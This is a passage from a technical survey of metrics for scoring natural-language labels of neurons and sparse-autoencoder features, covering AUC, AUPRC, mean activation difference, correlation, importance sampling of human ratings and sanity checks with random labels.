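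The neuron in the example is also zero on most images. If ties count as losses, "bird" falls from 0.75 to 0.5, because the perched birds no longer get half a point for tying with the teapots. A label that covers 100 random images would score about 0.01 instead of 0.5. For a unit that is either on or off, the strict score equals precision multiplied by the share of inputs outside the label that are inactive. That share is close to 1 when activations are rare, so the score nearly equals precision.

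This changes what the numbers mean, though it doesn't necessarily make the score worse. For a unit with continuous activations, 0.5 is chance level. For a feature that is active on 1% of inputs, a strict score of 0.5 means that about half of the inputs under the label activate it, fifty times the rate for a random label. When comparing ordinary neurons with sparse-autoencoder features, it is therefore better to count ties as half, or at least to state how they are counted.

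In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used inverse AUC, which they call "feature quality", to evaluate sparse autoencoders on six language and embedding models. They counted ties as half. Their inputs were sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, and their concepts paired a word with its role, such as "actor" as the subject. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder have no labels, so they gave each feature the concept with the best score on the training sentences, then scored that match on separate test sentences. Average quality ranged from 73% to 98% for these autoencoders, and from 97% to almost 100% for autoencoders trained to match the concepts.

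Even here, a label that is too narrow could still score well. Imagine a feature that is active whenever "actor" appears, whether as subject or object. The label "actor as the subject" covers only about half of the sentences that activate the feature. But only one in 77 of the sentences outside the label has "actor" as its object, so the inverse AUC is still 99.4%, about as high as most of the averages for the specially trained autoencoders. It is therefore hard to tell from this score alone whether a feature represents a word in a particular role or just the word. That distinction matters for Zhang and McCoy because their paper is about how models bind words to roles.

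### AUPRC: the area under the precision-recall curve

AUC is biased because it divides the false positives by the large number of inactive inputs. Replacing that ratio with precision, which divides by the number of inputs the label applies to, gives the precision-recall curve. The area under this curve, *AUPRC*, is a standard choice for rare positives in other fields, but Oikarinen, Yan and Weng knew of no earlier work that used it to evaluate neuron labels.

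To compute it, one goes through the distinct concept values from the highest to the lowest. At each value, all inputs with at least that value count as under the label, which gives a recall Rₖ and a precision Pₖ. AUPRC adds up the precisions, each weighted by the increase in recall at that step:

AUPRC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ, with R₀ = 0

A yes-or-no label has two steps. For "gull in flight", the first step contains the 50 gulls, with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. The second contains all 10,000 images, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. AUPRC is therefore 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.505. For "bird", the first step has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The second adds no recall, so AUPRC is 0.5.

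| Label | AUC | Inverse AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird in flight" (exact) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "gull in flight" (narrow) | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.505 |
| "bird" (broad) | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "submarine" (never applies) | 0.5 | undefined | 0.01 |
| "photograph" (always applies) | 0.5 | undefined | 0.01 |

Both errors reduce AUPRC by about half, however rarely the neuron activates. The broad label scores 0.5 at any frequency up to one half, while the narrow one scores 0.55 at a frequency of 10% and 0.5005 at 0.1%. AUPRC therefore passes both sanity checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng propose, whereas AUC and inverse AUC each fail one. Another possible remedy is to combine the two AUCs in a harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall.

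AUPRC has its own drawbacks. Its chance level equals the fraction of images on which the neuron is active, so a score of 0.3 is excellent for a neuron active on one image in a thousand but worse than chance for one active on half of them. It also needs an activation threshold. If the neuron counts as active on its top 5% of images, the correct label "bird in flight" has an AUPRC of only 0.24.

Swapping the roles of label and activations gives *inverse AUPRC*, which uses the raw activations and so avoids the threshold. It also works well for rare concepts, with 0.5 for "gull in flight" and 0.51 for "bird", but it fails for very common ones. If a neuron is active on just under half of the inputs, a label that covers twice as many applies to almost the whole dataset. Precision then stays close to 1 however low the cut-off is, and the broad label scores 0.999.

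## Mean activation difference

Unlike the thresholded and ranking scores above, the *mean activation difference*, or MAD, uses the size of the activations. It is the neuron's mean activation on the inputs under the label minus its mean activation on the others:

MAD = (mean of aᵢ where cᵢ = 1) − (mean of aᵢ where cᵢ = 0)

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng test this form. Like inverse AUC, it needs yes-or-no concept labels but no activation threshold. Unlike the earlier scores, it has no upper limit, because it is measured on the same scale as the neuron's activations.

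In the example with 10,000 images, where the neuron's activation is 1 on 100 images of flying birds and 0 elsewhere, the three labels score as follows.

| Label | Mean under the label | Mean elsewhere | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird in flight" (exact) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "gull in flight" (narrow) | 1 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| "bird" (broad) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The narrow label's score barely falls, because the 50 birds it leaves out are averaged with 9,900 inactive images. For an activation frequency γ, the score falls by γ/(2 − γ), which is about 5% when γ is 10% and 0.05% when γ is 0.1%. The broad label's score falls by half, however rare the concept is.

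Inverse balanced accuracy shows the same pattern. If a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 1, MAD is one less than twice the inverse balanced accuracy. MAD therefore adds information only when the neuron's activation can vary in strength, rather than just being on or off.

### Dividing by the spread of the controls

CoSy generates images from the label and compares them with a set of ordinary control images. Kopf and colleagues divide the difference by the standard deviation of the control activations:

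MAD (CoSy) = (mean on label images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

Statisticians call this quantity Glass's delta. A score of 5 means that images made from the label activate the neuron, on average, five standard deviations more than control images do.

For one neuron and one fixed control set, the control mean and standard deviation are the same for every label, so dividing by the standard deviation cannot change the order of the labels, which depends only on their mean activation. Suppose the 10,000 example images serve as controls, with a mean activation of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995. If the generator draws exactly what the label describes, "bird in flight" and "gull in flight" both score 9.95, so the narrow label no longer has the small penalty it had under the raw formula. "Bird" scores 4.92 if half of its pictures show birds in flight.

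The division does change comparisons between neurons. If one neuron's activations are in the hundreds and another's stay below 1, the first dominates any average of their raw differences. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten makes its raw MAD ten times larger but leaves CoSy's version unchanged.

The scores are still not fully comparable, because the standard deviation also depends on how often the neuron is active. For a neuron that is either 0 or 1, and active on a share γ of the controls, a perfect label scores

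√((1 − γ)/γ)

A perfect label scores 3 for a neuron with an activation frequency of 10%, 9.95 at 1% and 31.6 at 0.1%. A poor label for the rarest of these neurons, where only half of the label's images activate the neuron, would score 15.8, about five times as much as a perfect label for the most common one. If a sparse-autoencoder feature is zero on every control image, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined.

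MAD can vary greatly between networks even when the labels are equally good. Kopf and colleagues scored output neurons of four image classifiers, using the name of each neuron's class as its label, so all the labels were right. The average inverse AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 in every network. The average MAD was 6.46 for ResNet18, 7.11 for DenseNet161, 7.74 for GoogLeNet and 13.12 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The transformer's score is about twice as high because its activations are distributed differently, so a higher MAD in one network than in another is weak evidence of better labels.

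### When the narrower label scores higher

In the bird example, the narrow label scores almost as high as the exact one. A narrow label can score higher than the exact one when activations vary in strength. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 20 golden retrievers, 6 on 80 other dogs and 0 on the remaining 9,900 images. "Dog" is the exact label, since it covers every image that activates the neuron and no others.

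| Label | MAD | Inverse AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "golden retriever" | 9.95 | 1 | 0.64 |
| "dog" | 6.8 | 1 | 0.97 |

The mean activation is 10 for golden retrievers and 6.8 for dogs in general. The 80 dogs that "golden retriever" leaves out lower its score only by raising the mean of the other images from 0 to 0.05. Its mean activation difference is therefore 9.95, compared with 6.8 for "dog". Inverse AUC can't distinguish the two labels, since the images in each set have higher activations than all the images outside it.

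Correlation reverses the order, ranking "dog" above "golden retriever". For a yes-or-no label that applies to a share *p* of the inputs, correlation equals the raw MAD multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) and divided by the standard deviation of all the activations. The square root is 0.045 for "golden retriever" and 0.099 for "dog", and this difference more than makes up for the lower mean for "dog".

Whether MAD picks the wrong label here depends on what the label is for. "Dog" is better for predicting the neuron's activations, because someone using "golden retriever" would expect no response to a poodle, when the activation is 6. MAD's choice is wrong by the goal that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng set.

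Kopf and colleagues assume instead that a good explanation describes an input that strongly activates the neuron. They include MAD to measure how far the images made from a label maximise the activation. On that view, the higher score for "golden retriever" is correct, because golden retrievers activate the neuron most. The fullest description would be "dogs, especially golden retrievers", and "dog" alone leaves out a real difference of 4.

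The second view is hard to reconcile with Kopf and colleagues' own objection to judging a neuron by its top images, though. Maximising MAD against fixed controls means finding the label with the highest mean activation, and no label could score higher than one that fits only the single strongest image. Kopf and colleagues also leave open how broad a label should be. They suggest that "a round object" may be more informative than "a tennis ball" if a network will be used on several kinds of images. MAD doesn't help with that choice, since the label with the higher mean simply gets the higher score.

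It therefore seems best to use MAD to measure how strongly the labelled inputs activate the neuron, and another score to check how many activating inputs the label leaves out. Using MAD alone to choose between a category and its subcategories is risky, which may partly explain why it did so badly in Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's tests on known concepts once they added broader categories.

### The size of the response, and outliers

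MAD can distinguish between neurons that a ranking can't. For example, suppose two neurons have activations spread evenly between 0 and 1 on images without dogs. On every picture of a dog, the first has an activation of 1.1 and the second an activation of 50. The inverse AUC of "dog" is 1 for both, but CoSy's MAD, with the images without dogs as controls, is about 2 for the first and 171 for the second. The first neuron's activation on dogs is only slightly higher than its highest activations on the other images, so a little noise would mix them up.

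This is why Kopf and colleagues report both scores, which sometimes disagree. They compared labels from INVERT and CLIP-Dissect for 50 hidden neurons in each of six networks. In three of the networks, INVERT had the higher inverse AUC and CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, for example, INVERT had an inverse AUC of 0.96 and a MAD of 4.62, while CLIP-Dissect had 0.95 and 4.98.

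INVERT searches by inverse AUC, which may give it an advantage on that score, as Kopf and colleagues note. CLIP-Dissect looks for the concept that best matches the most strongly activating images, which could also help it on MAD. But the differences between the methods are small, and MAD varied widely across neurons, with standard deviations of 2.26 and 2.57 for that ResNet50. With 50 neurons, these differences are not strong evidence that either method is better.

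Because MAD uses the size of activations, a single extreme value can decide the score. Suppose an artefact gives the dog neuron an activation of 1,000 on one image of a teapot. If the dataset has 50 teapots and the neuron is inactive on the other 49, "teapot" has a mean of 20 and a MAD of 19.9, about three times the score of "dog". Its inverse AUC is 0.505, or roughly chance.

In CoSy's version, an outlier among the controls causes a different problem. With the original 10,000 images as controls and the dog images in place of generated ones, "dog" scores 9.68. Adding the artefact to one control image raises the standard deviation from 0.70 to 10.02 and lowers the score to 0.66. The order of the labels for this neuron stays the same, but anyone comparing neurons would conclude that this one has a bad label. Looking at the distribution of activations, or reporting medians next to the means,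 would reveal both problems.

### Which images serve as controls

Control images that happen to show the concept barely affect inverse AUC, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say the same of MAD.

That is nearly true of raw MAD when the concept is rare, but less true of CoSy's version, because a few strongly activating images can add a lot to the standard deviation. Kopf and colleagues repeated their test on output neurons after removing each neuron's own class from the controls. The average MAD rose from 6.46 to 6.59 for ResNet18 and from 13.12 to 14.7 for ViT-B/16, while the average inverse AUCs stayed the same to two decimal places.

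An increase of 12% is about what one would expect, even though one class makes up only a thousandth of the ImageNet validation images. If activations on images of the class lie 14.7 standard deviations above the rest, including one such image per thousand controls adds about a fifth to the variance. The more strongly a neuron responds to its concept, the more its score drops when the concept appears among the controls.

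### Related scores in other methods

At least two other methods used versions of MAD before CoSy or at about the same time. SASC (Singh et al., 2023) explains parts of language models, and MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024) explains neurons in vision models. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng classify the scores of both as close variants of MAD. SASC uses only generated texts and MAIA only generated images, whereas CoSy compares generated images with existing photographs.

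More recently, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a related score in *SAEExplainer*. They trained a language model to write labels for sparse-autoencoder features in other language models. To score a label, they had a language model write two sets of texts from it, one meant to activate the feature strongly and the other weakly. A text's activation is the highest value on any of its tokens. The score is the mean activation of the first set minus that of the second, without dividing by a standard deviation.

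He and colleagues also report an *input score*. For each feature, they compare the mean activation on five texts meant to activate it with the mean on five neutral texts. The score is the share of features for which the first mean is higher, so it uses the same comparison as the gap but ignores the size of the difference. For 300 features in layer 31 of the model Gemma-2-9B, they compared their labels with two sets from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels.

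| Source of the labels | High texts | Low texts | Gap | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 50.13 | 1.42 | 48.71 | 70.33% |
| Neuronpedia, written by GPT-5 | 72.46 | 1.42 | 71.04 | 86.33% |
| SAEExplainer | 75.49 | 1.19 | 74.30 | 84.33% |

SAEExplainer had the largest gap here and in the other five layers that He and colleagues tested, across three models. But GPT-5's labels passed the yes-or-no comparison for six more of the 300 features than SAEExplainer's did. That difference is small, but it shows that a larger average gap can come from stronger activations on some features, not only from more features with a working label.

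The averages also can't be compared across models. SAEExplainer's gap was 7.18 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 216.31 in one layer of Gemma-2-27B, mostly because the activations are on different scales.

In all the published comparisons, the mean activation of the low texts is less than 4% of that of the high texts, so the difference is almost equal to the mean activation of the high texts. This is expected for features that are inactive on most text. It also means that the low texts will rarely reveal that a label is too narrow, unless one of them happens to contain something that activates the feature but that the label leaves out.

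In one of He and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 had labelled a feature in Llama-3.1-8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written from that label contained "checks", "signs" and "sends", and the feature's activation was 0. SAEExplainer's label for the feature was about film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles produced an activation of 12.44, while the highest that Neuronpedia had recorded was 2.969. The first label is clearly wrong or much too broad. But the second test only used film titles, so it doesn't show whether the feature would respond just as strongly to "hates" in an ordinary sentence.

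SAEExplainer's training may make this kind of narrowness more likely. For each feature, the model writes several candidate labels, and a generator writes four texts from each. The candidate whose texts reach the highest activation becomes the preferred answer in training. He and colleagues compared pools of two, six and ten candidates on layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B. With larger pools, texts written from the labels activated the features more reliably, but a language model was worse at using the labels to recognise the text that Gemma produced when the feature was amplified.

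He and colleagues think that choosing labels by their highest activation narrows the labels' meaning. We would expect this from the dog example, but they didn't directly measure how broad the labels were, and they describe the results as fairly stable across the three pool sizes.

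## Correlation

Mean activation difference rewards a label for covering the strongest activations and hardly penalises it for leaving out weaker ones. *Pearson correlation* also uses the raw activations, but it does react to what a label leaves out. For n inputs,

r = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (SD(a) · SD(c))

where ā and c̄ are the means of the activation vector and the concept vector, and SD is the standard deviation. An input raises the score if its activation and its concept value are both above average or both below average, and lowers it if one is above and the other below. The result lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying all activations by ten, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference.

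A straight-line prediction of the activations from the concept vector accounts for a fraction r² of their variance. This fits quite closely with the goal of predicting activations from the label.

In the example with 10,000 images, "bird in flight" has a correlation of 1, "gull in flight" 0.71 and "bird" 0.70. Correlation is undefined for "photograph" and "submarine" because each of their concept vectors has the same value for every image, and therefore a standard deviation of zero.

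The inactive images can't inflate this score the way they inflate accuracy. For the exact label, each of the 100 flying birds adds 99 to the sum in the formula and each of the other 9,900 images adds about 0.01, so 1% of the dataset contributes 99% of the score.

When activations and labels are all 0 or 1 and the concept is rare, correlation nearly equals the geometric mean of precision and recall:

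r ≈ √(precision · recall)

The narrow label has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the broad label has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so both correlations are near √0.5, or 0.707. For an activation frequency γ, the exact values are √((1 − γ)/(2 − γ)) for the narrow label and √((1 − 2γ)/(2(1 − γ))) for the broad one.

| Activation frequency | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
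| 10% | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| 1% | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| 0.1% | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Both errors therefore lower the score by about 30%, however rare the concept is. Correlation is one of the few metrics that pass both of Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's sanity checks. It also needs no activation threshold and accepts graded concept values. Its main drawback is that it requires a concept value for every input in the probing dataset, or at least for a representative sample.

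### Where correlation can mislead

A few extreme activations can dominate the correlation. In the dog example, "dog" has a correlation of 0.97. The artefact that gave one teapot an activation of 1,000 lowers this to 0.07, while "teapot" gets 0.14. Correlation is less vulnerable than mean activation difference in one respect, since it doesn't give "teapot" a high score, but "teapot" still scores higher than "dog".

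Correlation also assumes that activation rises linearly with the concept value. This always holds for yes-or-no labels, because a line fits any two points, but it can fail for graded ones. Suppose SigLIP gives the label "bird in flight" a probability of 0.9 on 20 clear pictures, 0.1 on 80 where the bird is small, and 0 elsewhere. The neuron's activation is 1 on those 100 pictures and 0 on the rest. The label is exactly right, and its AUC and AUPRC are both 1, but its correlation is only 0.63. Correlation can even be zero when the concept completely determines the activation. This happens if a neuron is active only under partly cloudy skies, and the images are a third clear, a third partly cloudy and a third overcast, with concept values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for "cloudy".

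### Spearman correlation

*Spearman correlation* replaces each value with its rank and applies the same formula. This reduces the influence of outliers, since the teapot's activation of 1,000 becomes just the highest rank. But ranking also gives the thousands of irrelevant images far more influence.

Real neurons rarely have the same activation on every irrelevant image. Suppose the 9,900 images without flying birds all have slightly different activations near zero. In Spearman correlation, the step from rank 5,000 to rank 5,001 then counts as much as the step from the highest irrelevant image to the weakest flying bird. Even with every flying bird ranked at the top, the exact label has a correlation of only 0.17 with the neuron. At an activation frequency of 0.1%, the maximum is 0.05.

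A label with little to do with the neuron can score higher than that. Suppose "outdoor scene" applies to half of the images, and the neuron's activation is very slightly higher on outdoor images, which therefore rank 1,100 places higher on average. The label's Spearman correlation is then 0.19. Pearson correlation would give the exact label almost 1 and "outdoor scene" at most about 0.1.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say Spearman correlation fails both of their sanity checks because the score depends mostly on inputs that neither activate the neuron nor show the concept. The problem goes away if both vectors are exactly zero on those inputs, because the ranks then tie. A sparse autoencoder's activations can be exactly zero there, but SigLIP's probabilities still differ slightly between irrelevant images.

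### Cosine similarity

*Cosine similarity* leaves out the step of subtracting the means:

cosine = Σ aᵢcᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ cᵢ²)

If both vectors contain only zeros and ones, this equals √(precision · recall). It works well as long as the neuron's activation is close to zero on irrelevant inputs. The table shows the bird example after adding 1 to every activation, so the neuron's activation is 2 on flying birds and 1 on everything else.

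| Label | Correlation | Cosine | Cosine after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird in flight" (exact) | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "gull in flight" (narrow) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| "bird" (broad) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| "photograph" (always applies) | undefined | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The neuron still distinguishes flying birds from everything else perfectly, but "photograph" now has by far the best score, and "bird" also scores higher than the exact label.

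Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran this test on the concept neurons of a network trained on bird images. After they added 1 to the activations, cosine similarity's performance at telling correct labels from wrong ones fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443 according to the table in their appendix, or from 99.07% to 0.93% according to their text. By either set of figures, the metric became almost useless. Subtracting each neuron's mean activation first would prevent this, and subtracting the mean of the concept vector as well turns cosine similarity into Pearson correlation.

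### Top-and-random sampling

Getting concept values for every input takes a lot of work, but a small uniform sample works poorly when the concept is rare. If researchers draw 50 of the 10,000 images at random, there is a 61% chance that none shows a flying bird. The neuron is then inactive on the whole sample, and correlation is undefined.

*Top-and-random sampling* avoids this by taking half of the sample from the highest activations and half at random. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten texts, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. They then computed the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

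The sample always contains activating inputs, but it rarely contains the inputs that would show that a label is too broad. In a sample of 25 flying birds and 25 random images, the sizes that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used in their tests, there is a 78% chance that none of the random images shows a perched bird, and "bird" then has a correlation of exactly 1. With one perched bird in the sample, its correlation is still about 0.96, compared with 0.70 on the full dataset. "Gull in flight" covers about half of the 25 flying birds and gets roughly 0.58, compared with 0.71 on the full dataset. The correlation is computed as if the neuron were active half of the time, so a label loses much of its score by missing activating images and almost none by covering inactive ones. The score therefore behaves much like recall and has the same weakness as ratings of top-activating images.

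*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about GPT-4's scores. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but only a text containing "2001" can reveal the error. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does. In nearly all other cases, the label could get a perfect score.

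This somewhat overstates the problem, because the top texts can also reveal the error. GPT-4 predicts an activation for every token, and a text that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 a few words later. But this depends on chance, and for a label such as "bird" the counterexamples may be in other texts.

In work on sparse autoencoders, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) combined the same kind of sampling with Spearman correlation in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reused this scoring procedure in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to compare features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. They also asked Claude 3 Opus to rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's label matched the texts that activated it. They call this "specificity", but it is a graded form of recall because it measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active.

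### High scores beside low F1

Huang and colleagues also checked how accurate GPT-4's best labels were. About 1,700 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, or 0.6%, had labels with a score of at least 0.8. They drew 300 of these at random and built two sets of sentences for each:

- To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron was active on it.
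- To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them.

A neuron counted as active if its activation was above zero. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Randomly paired labels and neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained some information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. A neuron for colour words responded to violet and pink but not to magenta, and was also active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

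Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1, so a better score did not indicate a better label within this group. However, all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide any relationship, which weakens this evidence. It is more worrying that a score of 0.8 went with an F1 of only 0.56.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng attribute the gap to top-and-random sampling. That explains the low precision well, but not the low recall, since this sampling does penalise labels that miss activating inputs. Recall was probably low because the two tests used different activations. GPT-4's scores came largely from the strongest ones, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A label can fit the strongest activations and miss the weaker ones, as happened with the monarch butterfly neuron.

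Their test also has limits. With a threshold of zero, a label might lose recall because of activations too weak to matter. Precision depends on which phrases GPT-3.5 listed, not on how often those phrases occur in ordinary text. If a neuron is active on "red" and "blue" but not on "magenta" and "ochre", all four words count equally, although "red" is far more common. These choices could raise or lower the numbers, but they probably don't explain the whole difference between 0.8 and 0.56.

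Huang and colleagues then asked whether several neurons together would match a label better. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum with a cut-off, on groups of neurons with similar labels. The F1 score rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons, but a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more neurons, and choosing them by their labels helped little.

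### Correcting the sample for its bias

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their crowdsourcing study, oversamples the informative inputs and still estimates the correlation on the whole dataset. Its method is a form of *importance sampling*, which draws some inputs more often than others and then gives those inputs less weight.

Correlation is an average over all inputs, where each input contributes the product of its standardised activation and its standardised concept value. The estimate varies least from sample to sample if the chance of drawing an input is proportional to the size of that product. The true concept values are unknown before the raters have done their work, so the method uses a cheap approximation:

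1. SigLIP estimates, for every image, the probability that the label applies.
2. A program multiplies the standardised estimate by the standardised activation, and draws images in proportion to the size of the product. One draw in five is uniform instead, so every image has some chance of selection.
3. Raters say whether the label applies to the images drawn.
4. Each image gets a weight equal to its chance under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. The weighted sample then gives the mean and standard deviation of the concept vector, and finally the correlation.

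If SigLIP recognised every bird, 180 draws for the label "bird" in the example would contain about 140 flying birds, two perched birds and 38 other images. Each flying bird gets a weight of 0.013 and each perched one a weight of 1.02, so one perched bird counts as much as 79 flying ones. Top-and-random sampling would include about one perched bird in 180 images, but that bird would count no more than any other image. The weights, rather than the choice of images, therefore restore the penalty for a broad label.

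In the example, about 17% of such samples contain no perched bird, and "bird" would then get a perfect score. The correction removes the bias on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. This should be less of a problem with real neurons, because their activations vary on irrelevant images, which makes the method draw more of the images that the label wrongly covers.

Researchers who have no model like SigLIP can sample images by their activations alone. In the 2025 version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that this did worse than sampling with SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling. Researchers who use top-and-random sampling can therefore improve it simply by keeping the emphasis on high activations and adding the weights.

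### Combining the ratings

To correct for raters' mistakes, *Beyond Top Activations* replaces the usual majority vote with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. The method assumes that raters err independently and at the same rate, which the study puts at 23%.

Suppose two of three raters tick an image as showing the concept. A majority vote sets its concept value to 1, and averaging sets it to 0.67. With a prior of 5%, which the study uses when no other information about an image is available, Bayes' rule gives 0.15, because two mistaken ticks are more likely than the rare concept being present. Even three ticks give only 0.66. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If that prior is 90%, two ticks out of three raise it to 0.97.

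To measure the savings, the researchers had nine raters label 600 images for each of ten neurons and compared the estimated correlations with those from ImageNet's labels. They also simulated raters who are wrong 23% of the time. The savings are smaller than in the 2025 version, which used five neurons with 300 images each and measured a lower error rate.

| | 2025 version | *Beyond Top Activations* |
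|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a single rater | 13% | 23% |
| Reduction in images to rate | about 30× | about 13× |
| Reduction in ratings per image | about 5× | about 3× |
| Combined reduction in cost | about 150× | about 40× |
| Cost per neuron and label | $0.72 | $2.16 |

The newer figures are probably more reliable because they come from twice as many neurons. At $2.16 per pair, a study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs costs $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

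### Which labelling methods did best

These savings let Oikarinen and colleagues compare labelling methods by correlation in a study with human raters. They first scored a larger group of methods with SigLIP alone and kept the best five. Raters then judged labels for 100 neurons in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 180 images per label and three raters per image.

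Linear Explanations, one of the five methods, comes from earlier work by Oikarinen and Weng. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat", but in this study it could use only one concept. MAIA, another of the five, is a language-model agent that can look at images, generate new ones and edit them before it writes a label.

The table gives the average correlations, first with SigLIP as the only judge and then with raters, whose answers were combined using SigLIP's estimates as the prior.

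| Method | SigLIP, ResNet-50 | SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Raters, ResNet-50 | Raters, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it is the only one of these methods designed to fit the whole range of activations, while the others focus on the highest. If so, the result depends as much on the choice of metric as on the methods, since correlation measures fit across the whole range.

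The size of Linear Explanations' lead also depends on SigLIP. The tested version learns its labels from SigLIP's estimates, and the prior used to combine the ratings comes from the same family of models. With the uniform 5% prior instead, Linear Explanations scored 0.102 on ViT-B/16 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.093, a difference well within the noise. Linear Explanations still came first, but the evidence that it beats CLIP-Dissect is weaker than it appears in the table. Its advantage over MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect remained statistically significant.

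All the correlations are low. A value of 0.245 means that the label accounts for about 6% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Poor labels may be part of the reason, but a single concept also can't fully describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. When Linear Explanations could use more concepts, between four and five on average, its SigLIP-only score for the ResNet-50 neurons rose from 0.241 to 0.377, which still left about 86% of the variance unexplained.

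## Sanity checks with labels that are too broad, too narrow or random

A label picked at random would have a correlation of about zero, so 0.245 is better than it may look. *Sanity checks* make this kind of comparison. Researchers take a neuron whose correct label they know, replace the label with a worse one, and see whether the score falls. The difficulty of the check depends on the replacement. A random label is wrong about nearly everything, so any usable metric should give it a low score, but a label that is half right is much harder to distinguish from the correct one.

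### Random labels

Kopf and colleagues ran the easier check on CoSy's scores from generated images. They took 50 output neurons from each of four image classifiers and compared each neuron's correct label, its class name, with the name of a random class.

| Network | Inverse AUC, correct label | Inverse AUC, random label | MAD, correct label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
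| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Random labels score about chance on average (0.5 for inverse AUC and 0 for MAD). Leaving each neuron's own class out of the controls made little difference, and random labels then averaged between 0.49 and 0.52 on inverse AUC.

However, the inverse AUC of random labels has a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one random label in six scores above 0.7. An inverse AUC of 0.7 for a single neuron is therefore weak evidence for its label. The scores probably vary this much because images generated from one prompt resemble each other, so they tend to all activate a neuron slightly more, or all slightly less, than the average photograph does. MAD separates random from correct labels better here, since its standard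 deviation for random labels is only about 1, while correct labels average 6 or more.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) applied the same check to sparse-autoencoder features in the language model GPT-2 small. A commercial model called Jev used each label to predict a feature's activation on every token. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations across 49 features, but only 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels. A smaller open model scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Nearly all of each model's score therefore came from the information in the labels.

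Chen also tested how well a rule can score without reading the label. In *fuzzing*, a language model reads a label and a short text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia stores the results of many such tests, and its activating texts are usually cut so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

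The first figure is somewhat uncertain, because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks and Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the program had placed the marks in non-activating texts at random, the rule would score 0.880. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

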